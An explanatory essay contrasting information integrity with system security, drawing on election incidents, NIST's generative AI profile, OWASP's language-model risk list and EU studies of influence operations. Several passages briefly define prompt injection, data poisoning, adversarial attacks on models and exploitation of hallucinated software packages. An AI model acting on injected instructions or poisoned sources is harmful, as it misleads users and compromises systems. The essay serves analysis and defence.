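# Information integrity and system security as separate goals in AI deployment

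## What does each goal protect?

System security is the goal of keeping computers, data and AI models safe from unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. Information integrity is the goal of keeping information accurate, traceable and clear about uncertainty, so that people can form beliefs from evidence. Anyone who deploys a public AI system has reason to care about both, and people tend to call both "security". Security engineers also use the word "integrity", but more narrowly, to mean protection from unauthorised alteration.

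Either goal can fail while the other is met. A chatbot can send a voter to the wrong polling place even if nobody has broken into its servers, and a thief can copy a company's whole customer file without changing what anyone believes. Neither problem is specific to AI, and the difference is easiest to see in a case that involves very little AI.

### Four events at a county election office

Suppose a county election office runs a website that shows running vote totals on election night and lets people look up where they vote during the rest of the year. The office also keeps the voter register, with names and home addresses, on a server. The website isn't connected to the machines that count ballots, which the Bipartisan Policy Center, a US think tank, says is true of public election sites in general. Now consider four events.

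| | Beliefs unharmed | Beliefs harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **No breach** | An ordinary day | A fake video says polling has moved |
| **Breach** | An intruder quietly copies the voter register | An intruder alters the posted results |

Something like the quiet copying happened in Britain on a much larger scale. In August 2021 hackers got into the servers of the Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, and kept access until October 2022. The servers held the names and home addresses of about 40 million people. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), found that the commission had not installed months-old security updates, and that many accounts still had passwords identical or similar to the ones the service desk first gave out. It found no evidence that the breach caused direct harm.

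During that year, 40 million people falsely believed that their data was safe, but the intruders were not trying to persuade anyone. The "considerable public alarm" that the ICO acknowledged came only when the news broke. That news was true, so it left people better informed as well as more worried, which is a reason not to use worry to measure harm to people's beliefs.

The fake video has several recent counterparts. In September 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) debunked an AI-made clip of officers watching people vote. Closer to the event in the table, some Georgia voters got text messages on election day, 3 November 2026, saying that their polling place had changed. 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026) reports that Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary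 of state, told people to check their location on the state's own voter page. Sending such a text requires a phone number, but no AI or access to any election system. WSB-TV's *County says residents should not trust ‘unofficial signs with incorrect information’* (2026) reports that a week earlier, somebody had been putting up street signs with wrong election information in DeKalb County.

Altered results are rarer, and the fullest account of their possible effects is fictional. In *Election Website Tampering*, Rosenfeld (2024) imagined foreign hackers inflating one candidate's totals on the websites of three Wisconsin counties during a close presidential count. Officials find the intrusion and correct the display. No ballots are changed, but by then half the country has watched thousands of votes vanish on live television. The scenario is plausible because many newsrooms use counts from the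 Associated Press, whose clerks read county websites and type in the numbers. AP looks for at least two sources per county, but Rosenfeld points out that the local officials who talk to its reporters may be reading the same website.

In 2014, Ukrainian officials said they removed malicious software from the election commission's computers 40 minutes before results were due on television, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine election narrowly avoided 'wanton destruction' from hackers*. The software would have shown the far-right candidate Dmytro Yarosh winning with 37 percent of the vote, when he actually got about 1 percent. Russia's Channel One broadcast the false figures that evening. Joseph Kiniry, a voting-security expert, told the paper that there was no solid proof of the planted results, so the story is less certain than people who retell it tend to suggest. If the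 account is right, officials protected the system, but Russian viewers still saw false results because Channel One could broadcast them without the commission's display being wrong.

Information integrity can fail even when nobody attacks the election system. On election day in November 2026, a ballot scanner malfunctioned in Westchester County, New York. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) describes how the malfunction fed baseless theories that Democrats or their allies were suppressing Republican votes. CISA's *Election Results Reporting Risk and Mitigations*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that leads also shift as officials count more ballots, and that voters who don't expect this may grow suspicious.

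### Victims, attackers and repair

System security protects something with an owner. The county owns the server and the register, and it decides who may read them, change them or switch them off. A breach harms the county and the voters whose addresses it holds. The typical attacker has some technical skill and a motive, and might be a criminal who wants to sell the data or a foreign intelligence service. *Basic IT security failings left electoral register vulnerable* (The Irish News, 2024) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it likely that hackers affiliated with Beijing took the electoral register data. Security has failed if anyone read, changed or blocked something without permission. That test is fairly clear, though finding the answer may take a while, and the Electoral Commission needed over a year.

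The system's owner can do most of the repair. Administrators patch the software, reset the passwords and restore the files from backup. Ukraine's election commission did roughly this in 2014, when hackers deleted key files four days before the vote and officials had the system running again about two days later. The main exception is copied data, because nobody can take back the copies.

Information integrity protects the link between the evidence and what people come to believe, which no one owns. When it fails, the most obvious victim is the voter who goes to the wrong polling place, but it also harms everyone who has to live with a result that their neighbours refuse to accept. The attacker may be a foreign government, a local partisan or a prankster. There may also be no attacker, as with the scanner in Westchester. *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before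 sharing* (2026) reports another example without an attacker, from before the same election, in which the state's attorney general warned that chatbots can give incorrect poll locations and deadlines.

Information integrity fails when people come to believe something the evidence doesn't support because of what someone showed them or kept from them. This is harder to pin down than a security failure. The presence of false material doesn't establish it, since a false video that nobody believes has done no damage, and server logs don't record what people believe.

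No single party can repair a false belief, either. The county can publish a correction, but voters have to hear it, trust the county and change their minds, and newspapers, platforms and relatives all influence whether they do. Sometimes this goes well. A Georgia voter who doubted the text message, for example, could look up the right address in a minute. But a correction that arrives after the polls close repairs the belief without bringing back the vote. Correction looks less likely to succeed when the result itself is disputed. Rosenfeld's Wisconsin scenario is invented, but his pessimism has a real precedent. After the 2020 presidential election, courts and nearly all the mainstream media rejected the claims of fraud, yet those claims still helped bring about the violence of 6 January 2021.

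### Unaltered is not the same as true

Engineers usually divide system security into three properties, which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) set out for US government agencies. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means nobody changes or destroys the data without authorisation. Availability means authorised users can use the data and systems when they need them.

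An intruder who copies the register violates confidentiality, and one who alters the posted totals violates integrity. Attackers violated availability in Knox County, Tennessee, in May 2018, when they took the results site down for an hour on election night. *Tennessee hack shows election websites vulnerable* (NPR, 2018) reported that they also broke into the web server. The attack had no effect on the outcome, and a county spokesman told HuffPost that the trouble lay only in "how the election results were presented to the public". That answer is reassuring about system security, but it comes close to admitting a failure of information integrity, because the presentation is what most people see.

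System security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, none of which concerns whether the data is true. "Data integrity" is the clearer name for what engineers mean by "integrity."

Suppose a county clerk with full authority over the website posts a total she knows is wrong and signs it digitally. The false total passes every technical check. The signature is genuine, so readers can be sure that the figure came from the clerk's office and hasn't been changed since. The total also meets NIST's definition of integrity, which includes authenticity and "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer can't later deny having signed. Honest mistakes can pass the same checks and are much more common. Rosenfeld cites Bergen County, New Jersey, where in 2023 the clerk's office posted a wrong results file and then posted another one.

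The reverse is also possible in principle. Suppose the clerk mistypes 1,204 votes as 12,040, and an intruder who breaks into the site corrects the number. The page is now accurate, but its data integrity has failed because someone changed it without permission. The example is contrived, but it shows that information can be true without having data integrity.

Stolen emails are the more familiar example of a security breach that doesn't falsify information. In a "hack and leak", a hacker publishes a campaign's genuine messages, which breaches confidentiality but leaves the text exactly as the staff wrote it. Readers may learn something accurate from the messages, but they may also be misled if the leaker chose which ones to release.

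Data integrity helps people form accurate beliefs only if the data was accurate to begin with, because it preserves whatever was recorded. If an election clerk posts the correct count and nobody alters it, the figure on the screen is right. Getting the count right also requires ballots, audits and honest clerks.

### What "protecting belief" can mean

"Protecting what people believe" can mean at least three things, some of which sound sinister: keeping content accurate, keeping manipulation out of how people form beliefs, or making sure that people hold particular beliefs.

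Accuracy of content is the easiest of these to check. On this view, the county's job is to publish correct information and get false notices taken down. But accurate items can still mislead. If the county posted results only from the precincts that favoured one candidate, every number would be true, but most readers would get the wrong idea about the race. People may also disbelieve true content. In the 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger describes people using allegations of fakery to escape accountability, and mentions that claims about faked videos helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian minister.

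Because of those gaps, much of the recent work looks at the process instead. It focuses on whether voters can find evidence, tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and make up their minds without someone exploiting them. GFMD, a network of media development organisations, makes roughly the same distinction. It ties information integrity to the quality of content and uses "epistemic security" for the stability of the whole system by which a society comes to know things.

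The best-known statement of that idea is in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of workshops on imagined crises. Seger and colleagues define an epistemically secure society ("epistemic" means related to knowledge) as one that "reliably averts threats to the processes" by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. The definition doesn't name any belief that people ought to hold, and it doesn't require an enemy. The report considers both "adversaries and blunderers", whereas a security engineer used to asking who the attacker is would overlook a broken scanner or a mistaken chatbot.

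Securing particular beliefs is a different project, and most proponents don't defend it. Its problem is clear when the county is wrong. Suppose the scanner fault really did lose votes, and the county had set out to make everyone believe the count. If its campaign succeeded, voters would believe a false total. A voter who read the audit and concluded that the total was off would count as a failure of the campaign, although her reasoning is what the process view is meant to protect. A government licensed to instil the right beliefs would also need some of the techniques it was supposed to defend people against. Buzzell (2023), in a philosophy dissertation on states that defend their citizens against information threats (work that some call "cognitive security"), argues that this use of power needs its own ethics.

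The distinction between protecting a process and protecting a belief is not always easy to maintain in practice. Election officials say they want to protect "public confidence", and confidence in a result is a particular belief. Chris Davis, an election administrator in Knox County, described the goal more carefully after the 2018 attack. He told KSMU (2018) that website security was about public perception "as much as anything", but he wanted the information to be correct as well as trusted by visitors. Protecting trust is compatible with the process view only if that trust depends on the figures being right.

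Seger and colleagues face a similar difficulty. One of their recommendations is to "signal boost" reliable information that bears on decisions, which requires somebody to judge what is reliable. They say such judgements will usually benefit from the input of diverse communities and interest groups. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides when those groups disagree.

Epistemic security can also include system security as one of its means. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) lists seven areas for governments to work on, including cybersecurity, local news, media literacy and plans for how platforms should act in a crisis. Seger's example of a purely informational failure is Metro Bank in 2019. False rumours about the British bank's stability spread on WhatsApp, helped by a real fall in its share price, and customers withdrew their money although the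 bank was solvent throughout.

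## How do cybersecurity and AI risk standards define the two goals?

The older US security standards have no category for a rumour like the one about Metro Bank, because nobody tampered with the bank's computers. Federal agencies use NIST's 2004 standard, FIPS 199, to rate how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. They rate each type of information as low, moderate or high. In one worked example, an agency rates public information on a web server as moderate for both integrity and availability. Confidentiality doesn't apply because anyone may read the page.

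A county's results page would probably get similar ratings if the standard applied to counties. The ratings can partly account for what readers come to believe, because altering a public page does most of its damage by misleading them. An agency that expects serious confusion can rate integrity as high, but the confusion counts only if it results from an improper change to the data.

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, has a family of controls called "System and Information Integrity". Most concern software and have agencies patch flaws, block malicious code, filter spam and look for unauthorised changes. A few are closer to checks on accuracy. One has systems check that inputs have a sensible format and range, which could stop a clerk from entering 12,040 votes for a precinct with 2,000 voters but would not catch 1,240 typed in place of 1,204. Another has agencies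 check that the personal data they hold is accurate, and a third has them find alternative sources of information in case the main one is corrupted. These controls help keep an agency's own records right, but they don't deal with what the public believes.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a more general guide from 2024, has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover (Witte, 2026, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*). Under Protect, organisations safeguard the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their data. Under Recover, they update the public on their progress. These updates are about the closest the framework comes to addressing public belief, and they apply only after a security incident.

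### Separate entries in NIST's generative AI profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024), a voluntary profile for generative AI, uses "information integrity" in a much broader sense. It lists 12 risks, including Information Integrity as the eighth and Information Security, which here means system security, as the ninth.

The profile takes its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House research roadmap. High-integrity information distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion and inference, "acknowledges uncertainties", shows how much vetting it has had, and links back to its original sources. It is also accurate, and readers can verify it and trace who has handled it. A security engineer would recognise some of these qualities, such as authentication and a clear chain of custody, but the FIPS 199 definition does not include accuracy or acknowledgement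 of uncertainty.

| | Information Integrity (risk 8) | Information Security (risk 9) |
|---|---|---|
| **What generative AI makes worse** | Content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, hides uncertainty or feeds large disinformation campaigns | Hacking, malware and phishing get easier, and AI systems give attackers new targets |
| **Examples** | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market; deepfakes; disinformation aimed at particular groups | Models that find and exploit software flaws; prompt injection; data poisoning |
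| **Traits of trustworthy AI** | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; safe; valid and reliable | Secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced; safe; valid and reliable |
| **Some suggested actions** | Trace the origin of content; fact-check outputs; study how users perceive them | Test the system with attacks; keep an inventory of AI systems; set criteria for switching one off |

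Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, and data poisoning means planting material in its training data or sources. Both are attacks on the AI system, so the security entry covers AI as a target as well as a tool. The information integrity entry mostly treats AI as a source of bad content.

NIST maps both Information Integrity and Information Security to "safe" and "valid and reliable", but it maps only Information Security to "secure and resilient". A developer could therefore defend a chatbot against every known attack without making it more transparent or explainable, traits that NIST maps only to Information Integrity. The security entry also refers to the "integrity" of training data, code and model weights. There the word has its older meaning, data integrity, and NIST doesn't point out the change.

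Confabulation, the second risk on the list, also concerns belief. It is NIST's word for confidently stated but false output, which most people call hallucination. The seventh risk, Human-AI Configuration, covers people who rely on a system too much. Suppose a voter goes to the wrong school to vote. If the voter asked a chatbot and it made up the address, the risk is confabulation. If a prankster used a model to write a convincing fake notice, the risk is information integrity. If somebody hid instructions in a web page that the chatbot read, the risk is information security. The voter has the same false belief in each case, but a different team would probably have to fix the problem.

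NIST numbers these risks separately, but the boundaries between them are not firm. In a footnote, NIST offers one possible way to group them, partly derived from a UK-commissioned report on AI safety. It puts Information Integrity and Information Security together under misuse by humans, and Confabulation under technical malfunctions. Misuse fits a disinformation campaign, but NIST's description of information integrity also includes false content that people spread unintentionally, "particularly if the content stems from confabulations", and spreading something false by mistake is hard to call misuse. NIST adds that some risks cut across the groups.

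The suggested actions separate the two goals even less clearly. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. By a count of those tags, about 70 actions address information integrity, about 50 address information security and 15 address both. Some of the joint tags make sense. For example, one action is to compare the security of signed records of a picture's origin with industry standards, because anyone who relies on those records also has to stop attackers from forging them.

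Other tags are odd. NIST suggests testing whether a model reveals confidential or biometric information. This sounds like a confidentiality question, but its tags include Information Integrity and not Information Security. A check on how systems handle requests that could facilitate "manipulation, extortion, targeted impersonation" and cyberattacks is tagged Information Security but not Information Integrity. A company that used the tags to divide the work between two teams would assign some of it to the wrong team.

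Many of the information integrity actions deal with provenance, meaning where content came from and how it changed. Provenance is easier to check than truth, but checking it would not expose the clerk's signed false total. The profile also suggests comparing outputs with known facts, surveying users about whether content seems authentic, and studying how they might act on it. The last two are among the few suggestions in any of these standards that would produce evidence about what people believe.

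### The order to remove misinformation

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise its AI risk framework and remove references to misinformation, as well as to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, the online edition of that framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the 2024 profile supplements, carried a notice that a revised version was in progress.

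The instruction names the general framework but not the generative AI profile. NIST wrote the profile under an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the profile in June 2026, with no sign that NIST had withdrawn it. The profile's separate entries for the two goals were therefore still available, though their future was uncertain.

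If NIST applied the instruction to the profile too, it would have to rewrite or drop the information integrity entry, which depends on the words "misinformation" and "disinformation". The profile might then no longer list campaigns to deceive people as a risk. The security entry could stay as it is, and so could the confabulation entry, which describes a chatbot's false output without using either word.

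The government is still interested in what AI systems lead people to believe, however. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list its other tasks under the same plan. One is to consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline. Another is to research Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how far they follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Testing a model for propaganda is information integrity work by almost any definition. The plan keeps some of this work but removes a word that had become politically contentious, so NIST has no general heading for the work.

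Work on system security has moved faster. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity framework profile for Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026 NIST closed a consultation on a version of its Cybersecurity Framework for AI. In November it published a report on a workshop about handling AI incidents, which it now calls "SI" (super intelligence) incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a broad scope that includes attacks on these systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A chatbot that sends voters to the wrong place could presumably count as a malfunction. NIST also plans to update its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, so the two goals may end up sharing an incident procedure even if they have no shared definition.

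### Belief in lists of attacks on AI

Security researchers had to broaden the meaning of "integrity" to cover attacks on models. NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning with editions in 2024 and 2025, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a model unavailable, extract private information, misuse the model, or violate its integrity. An integrity attack makes the model produce wrong output, or output that serves the attacker.

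In the classic example, someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. The older definition of integrity barely fits this attack because nobody has altered the car's data or software. The taxonomy's definition is closer to a definition of accuracy because it depends on whether the output is correct. It can also cover attacks on what users believe, such as manipulating a chatbot into giving a user a false summary of a document.

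An integrity violation still requires an attacker. If a chatbot misreads a document on its own, the user gets the same false summary, but the taxonomy doesn't cover it because there was no attack. What counts as correct also depends on what the system is for. If a government builds a chatbot to deny a massacre and an intruder makes it tell the truth, the intruder has violated the chatbot's integrity.

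NIST is now drafting a successor to its earlier taxonomy, with the same title. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) again organises attacks by attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes its glossary as covering terms for the security of AI systems. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on attacks on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks, and invited comments until 18 December. This focus is reasonable, since a manipulated agent can take harmful actions without any person believing anything false, and it keeps the draft on system security rather than information integrity.

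OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, includes misinformation in its list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models. "Misinformation" is ninth in the 2025 edition and means false or misleading output that looks credible. An earlier edition had "Overreliance" in ninth place, which emphasised the user's misplaced trust.

OWASP illustrates the risk with two scenarios. In the first, attackers notice that coding assistants keep recommending software packages that don't exist. They publish malicious packages under those names, and programmers who believe the recommendations install them, which gives the attackers a way into their systems. In the second, a company offers a medical chatbot that isn't accurate enough, and patients are harmed. OWASP counts this as a failure of safety and security even though no attacker is involved.

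Putting both scenarios on the same list is practical for a developer with one checklist and one launch date. But OWASP describes misinformation as a vulnerability, which usually means a flaw someone can find and patch, and a model's tendency to invent things fits that description less well. OWASP also explains why misinformation matters in terms of breaches, damaged reputations and legal liability, which mainly harm the company. It treats harm to a patient who believed the chatbot largely as a source of those problems.

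### Studying influence operations as if they were intrusions

In December 2022, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its diplomatic service, the EEAS, published a joint report on how cybersecurity methods could help people who study propaganda. *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity* (Magonara and Malatras, with EEAS staff, 2022) uses the EEAS's definition of FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. States, other groups or their proxies may carry it out.

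This definition does not depend mainly on whether the content is true. A network of fake accounts that spreads accurate but damaging stories can count as FIMI, while a citizen who sincerely repeats a falsehood does not. NIST's entry on information integrity starts with the qualities of the content, so it would cover the citizen's falsehood but might apply less to the accurate stories. The EU approach means officials don't have to decide what is true, but it excludes chatbot mistakes, broken ballot scanners and other unintended failures.

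A focus on behaviour suits cybersecurity, where analysts already describe attackers by what they do. The US non-profit MITRE maintains their best-known catalogue, ATT&CK, which lists attackers' tactics, such as getting into a network, and the techniques they use for each. DISARM is modelled on ATT&CK but covers influence operations. Its tactics include developing content, establishing legitimacy and maximising exposure.

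Magonara and Malatras describe each event with both catalogues. They also record its likely motive, how long it lasted, how far it spread and who was responsible, if known. They make two entries for victims, one for the primary target and one for the secondary target. If an attacker takes over a social media account, its owner is the primary target and the followers are the secondary target, even though the attacker may care only about the followers. This keeps the two goals separate within one record, since the primary entry can describe a security failure and the secondary entry an attempt to mislead.

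They tested the method on 33 events from January 2020 to June 2022 that seemed to be motivated by information manipulation. Governments were the primary victims in 17 events, and the public or individuals were secondary victims in 22. The most common ATT&CK tactics were acquiring resources (such as web domains and accounts), getting into a network, and damaging or manipulating systems or data. Cyberattacks seemed to matter most early in an operation, for obtaining material and setting up the means to spread it, and less for the spreading itself. ENISA's *Cybersecurity & Foreign Interference in the EU Information Ecosystem*, which announced the study, mentions hack-and-leak operations and the takeover of authoritative accounts as examples of how cyberattacks and information manipulation connect.

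About two-thirds of the events had no attribution, and analysts relied on cybersecurity evidence to attribute the rest. This is probably the study's strongest argument for cooperation between the two fields. Servers and domain registrations sometimes give clues to who wrote a false article, even when the article itself does not.

The trial can't show how often influence operations involve hacking. ENISA had collected the events for its own monitoring, and a cybersecurity agency is likely to notice cases with a technical side. The analysts couldn't tell what asset had been affected in 13 of the 33 events. Some events were single incidents and others were whole operations, and some turned out not to meet the definition of FIMI. Magonara and Malatras acknowledge most of these limits and call their results a first indication.

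They also suggest that spotting certain ATT&CK techniques could warn of an influence operation. This might help when the target is a newspaper or an election office shortly before a vote. It seems weak as a general alarm, because ordinary criminals also register misleading domains and steal accounts, far more often than propagandists do.

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the agency's annual survey of cyber threats, analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. It has a separate chapter on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), written jointly with the European External Action Service (EEAS). The chapter describes 86 operations against EU bodies or the public institutions of member states. Known groups took part in 52 of them, and about one in seven recorded cases involved AI.

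The chapter is published with the rest of the survey, but it uses DISARM to describe techniques and draws on the EEAS's own monitoring. All the cases in the EEAS sample have suspected links to Russian operations, because the EEAS doesn't systematically collect such data on other operations. Boutemeur and colleagues warn readers not to infer general trends from the sample. So readers can't use the figure of 86 to judge whether influence operations are rarer than cyberattacks, or whether Russia runs most of them.

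### One operation in both catalogues

Operators of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, imitate Western news sites and publish articles hostile to the EU. During the 2025 Polish election campaign, they attacked the EU's environmental policies and accused Brussels of meddling in Polish decisions. The table follows such an article through the operation's usual steps to show what each of the two catalogues can describe. Codes that start with "TA" are tactics, and the others are techniques.

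| Step | DISARM | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Register a web address that resembles a real newspaper's | Establish Legitimacy (TA16) | Acquire domains (T1583.001) |
| Write an article attacking the EU | Develop Text-Based Content (T0085); Defame (T0140.001); Degrade Adversary (T0066) | No clear match |
| Open disposable social media accounts | Establish Social Assets (TA15) | Establish social media accounts (T1585.001) |
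| Buy adverts that lead to the article | Deliver Ads (T0114) | No match, because the entry on adverts (T1583.008) is about spreading malware |
| Have automated accounts share the link | Bots Amplify via Automated Forwarding and Reposting (T0049.003) | No clear match |

ATT&CK covers Doppelgänger's preparations but little of what follows. Its tactic for getting into a network doesn't appear, because the operators never break into the newspaper's systems. The entries that do appear are still useful, because a hosting company can shut down a domain without deciding whether an article is true, and the newspaper has a good reason to complain. But the shutdowns don't last, because the operators register the sites again under different domain endings and move to new hosts.

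If the operators had hacked the newspaper and posted the article on its real site, the ATT&CK column would gain entries for the break-in and the altered page. The DISARM column would change much less, because readers would see the same article, perhaps with more reason to trust it since the address would be genuine. An analyst who saw only the ATT&CK column would think the second case far more serious, and would be right about system security.

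Neither column records whether anyone believed the article. The 2022 method has a severity scale, but it measures reach and action. An event scores lowest if it stays within the network that launched it and higher if others notice it. The next level requires a harmless real-world action, such as a peaceful demonstration, and the highest requires harm, such as violence or dangerous self-medication.

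The scale is easier to apply than a measure of belief, because analysts can count shares and read about demonstrations in the news. But people share things to mock or debunk them, and a story can persuade many readers who do nothing visible. If a million Poles quietly came to believe a false story about the EU, the event could get the same score as one that a few hundred outsiders noticed and laughed at. The demonstrators might also have held their views before the operation began. Magonara and Malatras rightly concede that the effect on the secondary target is "often speculative".

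The EEAS has since put more effort into disrupting the operations. The executive summary of the Social Science Research Council's *4th EEAS Report on Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference Threats*, which covers cases from 2025, describes a "shift from diagnosis to impact". "Impact" here means impact on the attackers, through the service providers, intermediaries and proxies they depend on. Cataloguing behaviour suits this task because an official who wants to cut off Doppelgänger's hosting needs to know which companies supply it, and can act without knowing how many readers its articles persuaded.

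## How do election authorities divide the two jobs?

For several years one US agency both secured election systems and answered false claims about voting. The Trump administration ended most of that work in 2025 and began to rebuild part of it in the summer of 2026. Romania had to judge an election in which officials reported both cyberattacks and a covert online campaign.

### Two Russian operations in 2016

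Two Russian organisations tried to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election in different ways. Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, probed state election systems for weaknesses. In Illinois they got into the voter registration database and took data on thousands of voters, according to special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report on the interference. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have seen their posts.

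Illinois could fix the flaw that let the hackers in, but no election office could have stopped the posts, which required only accounts and people who wrote passable English. The GRU also combined the two methods by hacking Democratic Party emails and leaking them. However, *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) states that there is no evidence that a foreign government has ever affected voting machines or the count in a US election. It was published by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute that opposes the cuts.

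US intelligence agencies distinguish influence from interference in their assessments, according to the *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026) from the office of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Interference means tampering with things like ballots, vote counts or voter registration. The assessments concern foreign threats, so they wouldn't cover a fake text about a polling place sent by a local prankster.

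In 2016 the agencies chose not to tell the public the full scope of the Russian activity until after the election. Two years later, according to the Brennan Center, the director of national intelligence created the post of election threats executive to coordinate election intelligence and inform the public when appropriate.

### One agency for both

In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) designated election systems as critical infrastructure, like dams and power plants. This gave states and counties access to threat monitoring, vulnerability assessments and help after an incident, as the Brennan Center (2026) described in a statement to Congress. CISA, which Congress created within DHS in 2018, took over this work. The states run US elections and CISA has no authority over them, so its services were voluntary.

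Most of the services concerned system security. In a penetration test, CISA's staff tried to break into an election office's network and then told the office how to fix the weaknesses they found. In a tabletop exercise, officials talked through an emergency, such as a bomb threat on election day. CISA also placed election advisers in its 10 regions and paid for the EI-ISAC, a centre through which election offices shared warnings and got free security tools. In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out more than 700 cyber assessments and nearly 1,300 physical ones for election offices and their partners, according to agency figures quoted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

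CISA's work on beliefs was smaller. In 2020 it ran a web page called Rumor Control, which listed common false claims about voting and explained the procedures that made them wrong. CISA also forwarded election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies, which decided for themselves whether to remove them. Most of the later objections and lawsuits were about the forwarded reports, which could lead a company to remove somebody's post, rather than Rumor Control, which only added information. Brandon Wales, CISA's former executive director, said its work on misinformation and disinformation cost less than $2 million when the agency last checked, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, which put CISA's whole budget at about $3 billion.

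Having one agency do both jobs had practical advantages. In 2020, when Iranian operatives tried to influence the election, CISA helped put the intelligence into terms that election officials could act on. The officials then sent back information that helped the government understand what the Iranians were doing. Several people who work on elections told this to Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez for their CNN report, *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted as midterms near*.

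The political trouble also started that year, when President Trump dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs publicly affirmed that the election had been secure. Krebs was speaking about systems, which was plainly his job, but his statement contradicted Trump's claim that the election had been stolen. An agency that secures elections can't easily stay out of disputes about what people believe, because after a close result people will ask it whether the vote was secure.

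### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, paused all of the agency's election work for an internal review, and the agency put more than a dozen election staff on leave. The FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence. In March, the Trump administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which served state and local election officials (Karnowski and Smyth, *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm worries*, AP, 2025). CISA said that month that it had finished its review, but it has not published the review, according to a May letter from Senator Warner's office (2026).

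CISA lost roughly 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce. Most of them did not work on elections, so the total is a poor measure of what election offices lost. The election programme had only 14 staff by 2026, but it had also relied on people elsewhere in the agency, such as the teams that tested networks.

In May 2025 the White House proposed ending CISA's work on misinformation and disinformation. It isn't clear how much of that work was left. According to the news site CyberScoop, CISA said it had already ended the work under President Biden. But in April 2024 CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published guidance on foreign influence operations against elections. The Brennan Center also cites reports that more than a dozen CISA staff who monitored foreign disinformation campaigns left in 2025. Perhaps CISA had stopped dealing with social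 media posts but still followed foreign operations.

The intelligence agencies made cuts too. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress created in 2022, had become their hub for countering influence operations. During the 2024 campaign, intelligence officials regularly briefed the public, including about deepfake videos that spread falsehoods about Kamala Harris. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that her office (ODNI) would scale the centre back, and ODNI moved the centre's work to other teams. ODNI had already shed more than 500 people that year, about 30 percent of its staff. The State Department also closed its Global Engagement Center, which had coordinated responses to foreign propaganda.

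For months nobody outside ODNI knew whether it had an election threats executive for the 2026 midterms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). In May, news outlets reported that Gabbard had given the job to Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi. They briefed some Senate staff on 8 May, but by June the FBI and CISA had not met requests for similar briefings, according to a letter from Senator Warner's office (2026).

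The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that Gabbard's spokesperson said ODNI was giving "robust briefings, on par with" those of earlier election years. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) disagreed in July, saying their committee had received a single briefing, for staff. Warner, speaking to The Record, asked how anything the intelligence agencies found would reach local officials now that CISA had lost so many people. His question applies equally to a plot to hack a voter register and to a fake video.

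### The September plan and the October alerts

CISA published a new election security plan on 24 September 2026, 40 days before the midterms. According to an AP story on ABC News, *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026), the 13-page plan covers four main threats: software flaws, hacks of voter registration databases, insiders, and physical dangers such as bomb threats.

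*CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) reports that CISA advised election offices to install security updates faster, which may require changes to the rules for certifying voting machines. The agency also advised them to require a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in to a registration database, and to keep logs so that they can reverse unauthorised changes. To guard against insiders, CISA recommended old practices such as having two people from different parties handle ballots together.

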